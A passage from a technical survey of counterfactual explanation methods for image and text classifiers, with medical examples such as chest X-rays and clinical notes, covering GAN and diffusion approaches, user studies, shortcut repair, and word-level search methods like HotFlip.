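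Singla and colleagues also measured whether the edits made medical sense. Doctors diagnose an enlarged heart when its width exceeds half the width of the chest. Edits toward "enlarged heart" raised this ratio, and edits in the other direction lowered it. For fluid around the lungs, they scored how healthy the costophrenic recess looked. This is the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the chest wall, which fluid makes blunt. That score also changed as a doctor would expect. They conclude that the classifier relies on clinically relevant features.

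The measurements don't quite establish that the classifier responds to heart size. The adversarial loss makes each altered scan resemble real scans from the requested probability band. If most of those scans show large hearts, the generator will learn to enlarge the heart, even if the classifier responds to something else that tends to accompany a large heart. Applying the reverting test to the heart alone would test this more directly.

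*GANterfactual* gives an idea of how far a generator can go wrong without the classifier's help. It builds on CycleGAN, which trains one generator to turn images of class $X$ into class $Y$ and another to turn them back, with a penalty if the round trip doesn't restore the original. An ordinary CycleGAN learns from the labels in the training data and never consults the classifier. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, added a loss that does:

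$$L_{\text{counter}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert C(G(x)) - (0,1) \rVert^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\lVert C(F(y)) - (1,0) \rVert^2\big]$$

$C$ returns the classifier's probabilities for $X$ and $Y$, and $G$ and $F$ are the two generators. On 2,972 X-rays from a pneumonia dataset, the ordinary CycleGAN flipped 37.75 per cent of the predictions and the modified one 94.68 per cent. In most cases, the ordinary generator changed a scan toward what it had learned about the other class, but the classifier's prediction stayed the same. The modified version flipped predictions more often for healthy lungs (99.77 per cent) than for lungs with pneumonia (87.19 per cent).

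The targets (0, 1) and (1, 0) stand for complete certainty, so these images go well past the decision boundary. Mertes and colleagues wanted changes that laypeople could see, and they warn that experts may find the changes exaggerated. A target such as (0.49, 0.51) would stay closer to the boundary, but they hadn't tested such targets thoroughly.

Researchers may also leave the classifier out deliberately. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) separate what healthy and diseased scans have in common from what is specific to each group, then swap only the specific part. They see it as an advantage that a classifier's biases have less influence on the result. This makes the method better suited to studying a disease than to auditing a classifier, because an auditor is looking for those biases.

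### Steering a diffusion model

Most recent methods replace the GAN with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. In training, the original image $x_0$ gets mixed with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The share of noise grows with $t$, and the network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. To make a counterfactual, one adds enough noise to a scan to hide its details and then lets the network remove it in small steps. At each step the classifier's gradient shifts the predicted noise toward the target label $y'$:

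$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y' \mid x_t)$$

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that the weak point of this formula is that it needs the classifier's prediction for a noisy image, but an ordinary classifier is trained only on clean ones.

DiME, which introduced this kind of guidance to counterfactual images, removes all the noise at every step to get a clean picture for the classifier. That takes around 1,800 steps per counterfactual. FastDiME makes a single guess instead, by subtracting the predicted noise:

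$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

If a pixel has the value 0.5, the noise is 1 and $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network predicts noise of 0.9 instead of 1, its estimate of the clean pixel is (1.0 − 0.54) / 0.8, or about 0.58. The classifier then supplies a gradient for a slightly wrong image, and the error is larger when there is more noise. ACE instead starts with an adversarial attack on the image and uses the diffusion model to filter out unrealistic changes. *MaskDiME* (2026) adds masks that follow the classifier's gradient and confine the edit to the regions that matter most for the label.

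*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixes the image with 40 per cent noise and stays at that level instead of removing the noise gradually. A network predicts the clean image in one step. FiRe then uses the classifier's gradient to find which pixels matter most and how to change them, and updates the noisy version only in those places. It repeats this up to 15 times and stops as soon as the target label reaches a probability of 0.85. It copies the original pixels outside the edited region.

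Zeng and colleagues compared these methods on two tasks, adding or removing a smile in photographs of celebrities and removing a pacemaker from chest X-rays. In the table, "other attributes changed" is the average number of unrelated traits, such as hair color, that changed along with the smile, and "pixel change" is the average absolute difference from the original image.

| Method | Smile: flip rate | Smile: other attributes changed | Pacemaker: flip rate | Pacemaker: pixel change |
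|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.72 | 97.7% | 0.088 |
| ACE (version with the higher flip rate) | 97.6% | 2.94 | – | – |
| FastDiME | 99.0% | 3.12 | 100.0% | 0.058 |
| MaskDiME | 100.0% | 2.78 | 100.0% | 0.053 |
| FiRe | 100.0% | 1.71 | 100.0% | 0.049 |

The best methods now have similar flip rates, so they are compared on closeness to the original image, realism and speed. FiRe makes 1,000 smile counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes, about a third of the time MaskDiME takes. The amount of noise added has to be chosen carefully, because it affects both flip rate and realism. In a test on sharper photographs, 20 per cent noise flipped only 87.3 per cent of the smiles, because too much of the original survived. With 80 per cent noise, 99.9 per cent flipped, but the images were much less realistic.

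None of these figures measures faithfulness. Bender and colleagues argue that the whole field has this problem because it has concentrated on image quality and small changes and neglected what the classifier does. In their view, a blurry picture that correctly reveals a feature the classifier uses is worth more than a sharp one that doesn't.

### The generator's own habits

An experiment with beards shows how a generator can hide a classifier's behavior. Oueslati and colleagues built a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" and "young", into their diffusion model, C-VCE. The user overwrites a concept, say by setting "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the model then predicts the noise twice, once with the user's concepts $c'$ and once with those it infers from the image itself. It exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

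$$\epsilon^{(w)} = (1 + w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c') - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)$$

A mask limits the change to the relevant region and pulls the rest of the image back toward the original. On smiles, C-VCE flipped 97.9 per cent of a separate classifier's predictions, with an average pixel change of 0.0156. L-DVCE, which uses the classifier's gradient to guide the changes, flipped 99.8 per cent, with an average pixel change of 0.0227.

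Oueslati and colleagues then tried to add beards to women with both methods, a combination that hardly occurs in the training photographs. L-DVCE produced bearded women and flipped the classifier's prediction in 74.8 per cent of cases. C-VCE left the faces mostly unchanged and flipped 1.3 per cent. They present this as a strength, since C-VCE follows the correlations in its data, and for editing photographs they may be right. But C-VCE fails to explain the classifier, because its output doesn't show that adding a beard would have changed the prediction for most of the women. A generator trained on few images of young patients with enlarged hearts might similarly leave a young patient's heart unchanged, even though a larger heart would have flipped the prediction.

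Bender and colleagues point out that realistic counterfactuals can also mislead because a classifier's score has small local bumps and dips among realistic images. The nearest realistic counterfactual may exploit a dip that has little to do with how the classifier usually assigns labels. Their method, SCE, trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradients, but stops only when the original classifier changes its label. It also blocks changes it has already used, so a second counterfactual has to change something else. For a photograph that a classifier labels "blond", one counterfactual might darken the hair and the next add a beard, which would reveal that the classifier associates being blond with being a woman. Smoothing suits a doctor who wants to know how the classifier normally behaves, but it can hide weaknesses that an auditor would want to see.

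### Counterfactuals without a generator

Chowdhury and colleagues objected that separate generators explain one black box with another. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, extend this objection to all of the methods above. Their own method has no generator. It uses material from scans that the classifier called diseased to explain why the classifier called another scan healthy.

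The preparation happens once for each classifier. A tool called ReX blanks out parts of each diseased scan in many combinations and records which combinations keep the "diseased" label. It then uses these records to find a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the label when everything else is blank. In a stricter variant, removing the same pixels from the full scan must also change the label.

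To explain a healthy scan, the program finds the most similar diseased scan and collects the pixel values in its extracted set. It puts a small rectangle on the healthy scan where the extracted pixels were centered, and moves each pixel inside the rectangle a little toward the nearest collected value. Then it runs the classifier. If the label stays the same, it tries larger steps, and if those fail, it tries a larger rectangle. The same scan always produces the same result, and a doctor can choose where to put the rectangle.

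Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain scans that a classifier had labeled tumor-free, some of them wrongly. The stricter variant flipped the label on 85 per cent of the scans while staying within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. On 277 images of skin lesions, it flipped 67 per cent within a distance of 0.48. A GAN and a diffusion model flipped more of the skin images when larger changes were allowed, but some of the diffusion model's results showed a completely different lesion.

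The comparison also caught the GAN in a habit. Its altered images were much more alike than the originals had been, which suggests that it had found one kind of picture that flips the label and turned every scan into it. (Both datasets were small, with 110 patients in one and 1,250 images in the other, and the GAN and the diffusion model ran with their default training settings, so better-trained versions might behave better.)

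This answers the objection about the second black box but makes the images less realistic. A rectangle of shifted grays may flip the label for the same reason that noise does, and nothing in the method prevents it. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want the auditor to see when a small, medically meaningless change is enough for the classifier to report a tumor. A doctor who wants to know what a tumor looks like to this classifier will learn less from such an image. The analyst must still choose the blanking value, the distance measure and the shape of the rectangle. The published algorithm smooths the edges of the rectangle after the last check, so the smoothed image needs another run through the classifier. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

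### What people learned from the images

Singla and colleagues showed 12 radiology residents six chest X-rays with the classifier's decision under four conditions: no explanation, a heat map, a CycleGAN video and their own gradual video. Only the gradual video significantly improved the residents' understanding of the decision compared with no explanation. The residents preferred the CycleGAN's images for visual quality and for looking like the same patient, but those images were sometimes identical to the original and so did not explain the decision.

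Mertes and colleagues recruited laypeople online and analyzed the answers of 118. Each participant saw counterfactual images, LIME explanations, or heat maps from LRP, a method that traces a prediction back through the network to the pixels. Participants predicted the classifier's answers for 12 X-rays, half of which it had got wrong. The counterfactual group did much better than either of the other groups, by about one and a half standard deviations.

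Part of that advantage probably comes from the task. A counterfactual nearly always belongs to the opposite class, so a participant who saw the cloudiness in the lungs fade could work out that the classifier had predicted pneumonia. The heat maps contained no such clue. The participants' written answers afterwards are better evidence. When asked what the classifier relies on, those who had seen counterfactuals were more likely to correctly mention cloudy or clear lungs, while people in the other groups often named organs or regions. Worryingly, the LIME group trusted the system about as much as the counterfactual group did, although it understood the classifier far less well.

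A hospital mainly needs to know whether an explanation helps a doctor notice that the classifier is wrong. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) presents an experiment, first published by Cohen and colleagues, designed to test this. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, looked at 240 X-rays, 40 for each of six conditions that a classifier had predicted. Half of the predictions were false positives. The radiologists saw every X-ray twice, once with three conventional heat maps and once with a Latent Shift video, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

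With the video, the radiologists' confidence in the classifier's correct predictions rose by 0.15 points on average (standard deviation 0.95, p = 0.01). Their confidence in its wrong predictions should have fallen, but it showed no detectable change (a rise of 0.04 points, standard deviation 1.06, p = 0.57). The 0.11-point difference between the two results is also uncertain, since its standard error is about 0.09 if one treats the 240 ratings in each group as independent.

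The results were better for two conditions. For a mass in the lung, confidence rose by 0.25 when the prediction was correct and fell by 0.15 when it was wrong. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03. These results are tentative because they are the best two of six conditions, with 40 ratings behind each figure. The result for masses does have a plausible explanation. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin to deliver drugs, for a mass. In the video, the port shrank as the prediction fell, and the radiologists could see that there was no mass.

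### Finding and removing shortcuts

Mistaking a port for a mass is an error of recognition. The same two radiologists may also have found a shortcut, which is a feature that the classifier uses because it happened to accompany the right answer in the training data. Doctors often treat pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a tube to let the air out, so chest tubes and pneumothorax often appear together in the training scans. After watching the videos, one radiologist was sure that the classifier "sometimes predicts pneumothorax just because there is a chest tube". This would be dangerous in practice, because the patients who most need the diagnosis don't have a tube yet.

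Other evidence in the study fits this suspicion. The classifier separated scans with and without pneumothorax reasonably well, yet the areas that the explanations highlighted hardly overlapped with those that experts had marked. Cohen and colleagues think the likely cause is image resolution, since the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung may be too fine for the classifier to detect at 224 by 224 pixels. But the remark about the tube remains one reader's impression. To confirm it, someone would have to remove the tube from each scan without changing the lung and measure how far the prediction falls.

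The methods that remove a pacemaker could do this kind of edit. Their flip rates of 100 per cent in the pacemaker test show that they can erase the device, but it is harder to test how that affects a diagnosis. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) adapt a general image generator to show how a patient's X-ray would have looked under other circumstances. They report that such images can be used to detect and reduce shortcut learning in a medical classifier.

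Singla and colleagues worked to keep pacemakers in the generated images. This makes sense if the aim is to show a doctor the same patient with and without a disease. But if the classifier is using the pacemaker as a shortcut, a generator trained to preserve pacemakers is less likely to reveal that.

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) go on to repair the classifier. In one of their examples, a classifier has to recognize blond hair, but its training photographs contain very few blond men, so it has partly learned to recognize women. When the generator is used to turn a blond woman into someone "not blond", it sometimes produces a man whose hair is just as blond, and the classifier's label still flips.

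A teacher, who may be a person, then compares the two pictures and decides whether the relevant feature, here hair color, has really changed. It hasn't, so the new picture enters the training data with the label "blond". If the hair had turned dark, the label would have been "not blond". After each round, the classifier trains again on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats. The teacher needs to know what blond hair looks like but doesn't have to guess the shortcut in advance. The process also supplies pictures of blond men, of which the original data had too few.

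Ordinary test accuracy does not reliably show when the repair is complete, because the test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs and contain the same false correlation. Bender and colleagues instead track the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts. They tested the method on five datasets, including microscope slides of possible cancer tissue, where a classifier can use traces left by the hospital's scanner and staining. The method outperformed the alternatives, and the gains were largest when there were few training images and the false correlation was strong.

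Reviewing thousands of pairs is too much for a person, so Bender and colleagues also use automatic teachers, such as a classifier trained on data without the false correlation. A hospital that already had such a classifier would have little need to repair the original one. The method also depends on the generator, because the teacher can't detect the problem if the generator can't draw the feature that the classifier exploits.

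Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, got a similar benefit without a teacher. They trained classifiers on realistic counterfactuals and gave every one the target label. A person would consider those labels wrong, yet the classifiers were accurate on ordinary images and depended less on false correlations. The small changes that produce a counterfactual must therefore carry usable information about the target class. It is harder to explain why classifiers rely less on shortcuts when nobody corrects the labels, and the result doesn't mean that a hospital could do without the teacher.

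### What makes images suitable

These methods succeed on images largely because pixel values and codes are continuous, so a search can change them slightly and see how the score changes. Singla and colleagues plotted the probability they had requested against the one the classifier returned, and the line rose steadily whatever the scan's original prediction. Even the method of Kelly and colleagues, which needs no gradients, relies on changing gray values in small steps.

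When gradients are available, they save a lot of trial and error, provided the search can use them repeatedly. In tests of FiRe, one round of guidance flipped 41.6 per cent of the smiles, and 15 rounds at the same noise level flipped 95.2 per cent, before Zeng and colleagues added any masks. The gradients are useful only because the generator is also smooth. A small step in an autoencoder's code produces a slightly different X-ray, and with a good decoder the images in between are plausible.

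People can also check the result quickly. Mertes and colleagues gave participants a slider that faded the original image into the counterfactual, and Cohen and colleagues used a video beside a heat map of the changes. A radiologist who sees a port shrink can tell that the classifier has made a mistake without knowing anything about codes or gradients.

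## Why the image methods do not carry over to text

Text doesn't allow the small steps that the image methods rely on, because a note can't contain a word that is 3 per cent of the way from "severe" to "mild". One could instead run the image search on the embeddings, but it is hard to convert the result back into words.

### Rounding to the nearest word

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and a classifier is given the sentence "Patient reports severe chest pain". Its score is $2e_1 + e_2 - 5$, where $(e_1, e_2)$ is the embedding of the third word, "severe". A positive score means "high risk".

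| Third word | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| severe | (3, 1) | 2 |
| mild | (1, 2) | −1 |
| Tuesday | (0.5, −0.5) | −4.5 |

The gradient is (2, 1). A step of size $t$ against it leads to $(3 - 2t,\; 1 - t)$, where the score is $2 - 5t$, so the label flips once $t$ exceeds 0.4. At $t = 0.45$ the point is (2.1, 0.55) and the score is −0.25. No word has that embedding. The nearest word is "severe", about 1.0 away, so rounding to it restores the original sentence and label.

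A longer step, $t = 1$, leads to (1, 0), where the nearest word is "Tuesday", 0.7 away, while "mild" is 2 away. "Patient reports Tuesday chest pain" gets the low-risk label, so it is a valid but useless counterfactual. No step size leads to "mild". The nearest word is "severe" until $t$ reaches about 0.65 and "Tuesday" from then on, even though "mild" is closer to "severe" than "Tuesday" is and would also have flipped the label.

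A real note has more room for this kind of failure. With 300 tokens and 768 numbers per embedding, it has 230,400 numbers, over four times as many as the chest X-ray had pixels. A search can flip the label by shifting all of them a tiny amount, just as it can with pixels. Every embedding then rounds back to its own word and the flip disappears. (Pixels need rounding too, to one of 256 shades, but neighboring shades look almost the same.)

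The gradient can still suggest which words to try. Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, shift the embeddings $e_j$ of a text toward the target label while penalizing the total shift:

$$\min_{E'} \; \mathrm{CE}(M(E'), y') + \sum_j |e'_j - e_j|$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier $M$ gives the target label $y'$ a low probability. Instead of rounding the shifted embeddings, Pope and Fern pass them to a language model, which proposes up to 30 replacement words for each position. On short film reviews, this method failed to flip 4.2 per cent of one classifier's predictions. When they skipped the shifting and had the language model propose words from the original text, failures rose to 7.3 per cent, but perplexity fell from 72.4 to 63.3. Shifting the embeddings therefore helped to find words that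 flip the label but made the text less natural. Pope and Fern attribute this to the shifted embeddings, which can be unlike any that the language model has processed in real text.

### Counting the possible edits

One could also ignore the embeddings and simply try different words. Take a note of 300 words and allow 20 candidate replacements for each. The number of texts that differ from the note in exactly three words is

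$$\binom{300}{3} \times 20^3 = 4{,}455{,}100 \times 8{,}000 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{10}$$

There are only 6,000 texts with one replacement and about 18 million with two, but a classifier that reads 1,000 notes a second would need more than a year to go through all the texts with three.

Text is harder to search than X-rays, even though there are vastly more possible X-rays. The gradient gives an image search a usable direction for every pixel at once, so the search never has to list the possible images. A text search has to pick from separate alternatives, and Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that the number of alternatives at each step grows with the length of the text. They allow their own program 2,000 calls to its language models per text and estimate that MiCE, the editing method of Ross and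 colleagues, needs about 1,080.

Changing one word at a time takes little compute but can fail to find a counterfactual. If a note mentions both "fever" and "chills" and either is enough for "high risk", no single replacement will flip the label. Practical methods therefore use the classifier to narrow down which words to change.

### Small edits and small changes in meaning

In the earlier chest pain example, changing a single word, "severe", to "no" reversed the finding. Conversely, rewriting "The patient has difficulty breathing" as "She is short of breath" replaces every word but leaves the finding unchanged.

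Comparing embeddings of whole sentences is supposed to solve this problem. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tried it on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a paraphrase and a negation. People had rated the similarity of the sentence and its paraphrase at 0.96 out of 1. The similarities below come from one of the nine embedding models that Cao compared.

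| Compared with the original sentence | Normalized edit distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| The original with "not" added | 0.14 | 0.94 |

The sentence with the opposite meaning is closer to the original by both measures. Eight of the nine models ranked the pairs this way, and the ninth gave both pairs a similarity of 0.95.

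The models do badly on the polar bear sentence, and such failures are not rare. Among sentence pairs that people rated above 0.8, the models put the paraphrase closer than the negation 77 per cent of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer about half the time. Cao improved the results without retraining the models by giving more weight to some of the numbers in each embedding. The embeddings therefore contain information about negation, but the topic of the sentence outweighs it.

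Medical text has the same problem. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, an older study, found that all the models it tested scored negated sentences and sentences with antonyms as more similar, on average, than true paraphrases, though the sample was too small for a significance test. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that a pretrained image-text model barely separated "pleural effusion", meaning fluid around the lungs, from "no pleural effusion". After further training on statements with opposite meanings, the model separated them much better.

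A doctor may want to see a counterfactual that reverses a finding, but neither edit distance nor embedding distance measures how different the two patients are. "The nearest counterfactual" may therefore describe a much healthier person or the same person in slightly different words. The choice of distance can also decide which method looks better. On restaurant and business reviews of up to 256 words, MiCE's counterfactuals were closer to the originals by edit distance (0.27, against 0.56 for Gilo and Markovitch's program), but the program's were closer by embedding distance (0.066 against 0.084). The program had an advantage here because it can search using whichever distance the user specifies, while MiCE would need retraining.

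### Validity, minimality and plausibility

Sometimes changing one word is enough for a valid, minimal and plausible counterfactual, as when "best" becomes "worst" in a restaurant review. Clinical sentences are often harder to edit this way. Suppose a classifier's prediction changes to "low risk" whenever "intubated" is removed from "He was intubated for respiratory failure and remains on the ventilator". Deleting the word is valid and minimal but leaves a broken sentence. Replacing it with "observed" repairs the grammar, but the sentence is implausible because the man is still on a ventilator. Changing "ventilator" to "ward" as well makes the sentence plausible, but this second edit wasn't needed to change the prediction, and a reader who sees both edits can't tell which one changed it.

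Pope and Fern measured part of this trade-off by raising the share of words that a method could replace from 10 to 50 per cent. The methods they compared then failed less often but produced less natural text. These methods all swap single words, so each extra replacement is another chance to damage the sentence.

A generator that writes fluent text has a different weakness, which is changing too much. It is trained to produce probable wording, and changing one word may make different wording more probable in the rest of the sentence. If it also works without the classifier, nothing directs its changes to the words that affect the label.

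Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, found a way to detect unnecessary changes without knowing the ideal edit. Suppose a method $f$ turns text $A$ into $B$. They give $B$ back to the method, which turns it into $C$. If the second edit is longer than the first, it wasn't minimal, because simply restoring $A$ would have been shorter. They call the excess the method's inconsistency:

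$$\mathrm{inc}(f, x) = \max\big(0,\; d(f(f(x)), f(x)) - d(f(x), x)\big)$$

Three methods were tested on 500 film reviews. TextFooler is an adversarial attack that replaces words with synonyms. MiCE fills in masked words and uses the classifier to guide its edits. Polyjuice is a language model that rewrites text without using the classifier.

| Method | Flip rate | Average excess, in words |
|---|---|---|
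| TextFooler | 62% | 0.01 |
| MiCE | 100% | 0.86 |
| Polyjuice | 87% | 6.21 |

The method that changed the fewest words also flipped the fewest labels. On forum posts with 20 possible topics, MiCE's excess rose to 11.11 words, but this figure is harder to interpret because MiCE edits each post toward one particular topic. If that isn't the topic of $A$, restoring $A$ would not have been a valid answer.

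The measure also misses many edits that are larger than necessary. Polyjuice, for example, cut the film reviews from 204 tokens to 29 on average. After a cut that large, the second edit can change more than it needs to and still be smaller than the first, so a low excess doesn't prove that a method makes minimal edits.

### An adversarially trained text generator

Before large language models became the usual generators, Robeer, Bex and Feelders tried to adapt the GAN method to text in *Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals* (2021). Singla and colleagues' X-ray generator could learn from the classifier's output on each altered scan because gradients can pass through pixels. Gradients can't pass through a choice of words, so Robeer and colleagues trained their generator entirely on embeddings.

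Their system, CounterfactualGAN, has an encoder that turns a sentence into embeddings, a generator $G$ that alters them toward a target $y'$, and a decoder that turns the result back into words:

$$x' = \mathrm{Dec}\big(G(\mathrm{Enc}(x),\, y')\big)$$

The encoder is a small version of BERT, a language model from 2018. Training has two phases. In the first, the encoder and decoder learn to reproduce sentences, and one part of the discriminator learns to predict the classifier's output from the embeddings. This imitation is necessary because the classifier reads words and can't score an altered embedding. In the second phase, the encoder and decoder stay fixed while the generator learns to minimize

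$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{tgt}} L_{\text{tgt}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}} L_{\text{rec}}$$

These terms correspond to the adversarial, classifier and reconstruction losses of the X-ray method. But $L_{\text{tgt}}$ is computed from the imitation of the classifier, so the generator can learn to exploit the imitation's mistakes. The system uses the classifier itself only at the end, when it decodes five candidate sentences and keeps the one for which the classifier's output is closest to the target.

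Robeer and colleagues compared CounterfactualGAN with four methods that delete or replace words. They used tweets, film reviews and pairs of sentences, with three predictive models for each. CounterfactualGAN came closest to the requested outputs in six of the nine combinations of text type and model. When 196 native English speakers judged pairs of counterfactuals, they preferred CounterfactualGAN's sentences to those of each other method in most comparisons.

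The sentences averaged about 20 words, far fewer than a clinical note. Robeer and colleagues wanted changes that people would notice, so they counted a larger difference in meaning as better, unlike the definition of Wachter and colleagues. Their own examples vary in quality. For "the movie has lots of dancing and fabulous music", one candidate changed "lots" to "loads" and "fabulous" to "terrible", although only the second change affects whether the review is positive. Another candidate read "the movie has a loss of music and terrible music". The decoder probably contributes to such errors because it is a single layer that scores the words for each position separately.

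A later test by another group was much less favorable. Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2023), in *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box*, ran CounterfactualGAN on news headlines, text messages and film reviews, with 100 texts for each combination of dataset and classifier. It flipped between 3 and 50 per cent of the predictions, while masking influential words flipped between 42 and 100 per cent. Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. Robeer and colleagues drew five random targets for each sentence, and with only two labels, some of those targets were probably the label the sentence already had. They also tuned the system separately for each dataset and model.

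Small changes to embeddings can produce garbled text. CounterfactualGAN, for example, turned "This is one of Polanski's best films" into "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence' s all". A method that directly replaced words changed "best" to "worst". Delaunay and colleagues conclude that nothing guarantees that a small change to the embeddings will be a small change in the text. CounterfactualGAN still had the best average fluency score of the six methods they tested, so a good average does not rule out sentences like this one. It took between 72 and 113 minutes to train on each dataset, and then about a second to produce a counterfactual.

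### What is easier with text

The separateness of words also makes the reverting test easy to apply, because comparing two texts gives a complete list of the edits, such as "120 to 80" and "severe to mild". By contrast, when a generator narrows the heart in an X-ray, thousands of pixels change together, including some in the lungs and ribs. The analyst has to decide which pixels belong to the heart before restoring it, and the restored patch may not fit the rest of the image.

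Pope and Fern use this to estimate a Shapley value, the kind of average that SHAP uses, for each proposed replacement. Some of the replacements they found seemed to work only in combination. The list of edits is less useful when a generator has rewritten a whole sentence, because there may be several ways to match the old words with the new ones and no natural order in which to undo the edits.

Text also has no close equivalent of changing every pixel by one shade. Apart from tricks with invisible characters, every edit to a note is visible, even a misspelling. Short edits can also be searched exhaustively. At 1,000 notes a second, running the classifier on all 6,000 single-word replacements in the 300-word note takes six seconds. If none of them flips the label, no one-word counterfactual exists among those candidates, a guarantee that a gradient search over pixels can't give.

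## Searching for word edits with the classifier's help

A note has too many possible edits to try them all, but the classifier's outputs can help narrow the search. The probability it returns after each edit shows whether the text moved closer to the target label. If the classifier is a neural network, its gradients also indicate which words matter most.

### Removing words

The simplest edit is a deletion. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, define an explanation as a set of words $E$ from a document $D$ such that

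$$f(D \setminus E) \neq f(D) \quad \text{and} \quad f(D \setminus E') = f(D) \;\text{ for every smaller set } E' \subset E$$

Removing all the words in $E$ changes the label, and removing only some of them does not.

Their program removes each word separately and measures how far the score falls. It starts with the word whose removal lowers the score most, tries removing each remaining word along with it, and continues from the best set so far. Suppose a note has a high-risk score of 2.0, to which "ventilator" contributes 1.2, "sepsis" 0.9 and "fever" 0.4. No single removal flips the label. Removing "ventilator" lowers the score most, to 0.8. Removing "fever" as well gives 0.4, while removing "sepsis" as well gives −0.1, which flips the label, so the explanation is "ventilator" and "sepsis". When the contributions of the words simply add up, as they do here, no explanation is shorter than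 the first one the program finds, but this is not guaranteed for other classifiers.

Martens and Provost tested the program on web pages that a firm had to sort into adult and non-adult so that advertisers could avoid the adult ones. The classifiers were support vector machines, an older kind of model, and used only word frequencies. With at most 30 removals allowed, the program found explanations for 84 per cent of the "adult" labels from a linear classifier. The shortest explanations averaged 15 words, and finding one took about three seconds. For a nonlinear classifier, it found explanations for 82 per cent, with 11 words on average, but took nearly three minutes because the classifier was slow. Some of the words looked odd at first, such as "welcome", which counted as evidence of adult content because many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their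 age.

Deletion works less well when a label depends on something missing. A page may be classified as non-adult because it contains none of the many word combinations that suggest adult content, and Martens and Provost largely set such labels aside. A "low risk" label on a clinical note has the same problem, since the words that would have made it "high risk" are probably not in the note. Deletion also works better for a classifier that only counts words than for a network that processes them in order. Deleting words gives the network a broken sentence, and the damage itself may flip the label.

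### Estimating the effect of a new word

Substitution can bring in words that the note lacks, but there are many more substitutions than deletions. Even at 1,000 notes a second, a classifier would need two and a half hours for the nine million one-word variants of a 300-word note. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient to estimate the effect of every substitution at once. If $s$ is the score and $e$ the embedding of the word in question, the estimate is

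$$\Delta s \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla_{e}\, s$$

One run of the classifier and one gradient computation supply everything except the embeddings of the new words, which are already in a table. (Ebrahimi and colleagues state the formula for inputs coded as lists of zeros with a single 1, which comes to the same thing.)

In the earlier example, "Patient reports severe chest pain", the score was 2, the gradient was (2, 1) and the embedding of "severe" was (3, 1). Replacing "severe" with "mild", at (1, 2), changes the embedding by (−2, 1). The dot product of this change and the gradient is −4 + 1 = −3, so the estimated new score is −1. Replacing "severe" with "Tuesday", at (0.5, −0.5), changes the score by an estimated −6.5, to −4.5. HotFlip chooses "Tuesday" over "mild" because it selects the word with the largest estimated effect, whether or not the sentence makes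 sense.

Both estimates are exact because that toy score is linear. A real network's gradient changes from point to point, and a new word can be far from the old one. Suppose the score were $e_1^2 + e_2 - 8$. "Severe" would still score 2, but the gradient there would be (6, 1). For a word such as "unbearable" at (−3, 1.5), the estimated change is −35.5, which would make the note very low risk. The actual new score is 2.5. The estimate is therefore useful for shortlisting words, but confirming a flip requires running the classifier on the edited note.

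To change several words, HotFlip uses a beam search. It keeps a fixed number of the most promising partly edited texts, recomputes the gradient for each, makes another substitution and again keeps the best.

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip to attack classifiers, mostly ones that read text letter by letter. In a news item about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from "world" to "science and technology", which it gave a probability of 95 per cent. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods, uses HotFlip to show how closely attribution and adversarial examples are related, since the same gradient can be used to highlight a word or select its replacement.

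### Filling gaps for a chosen label

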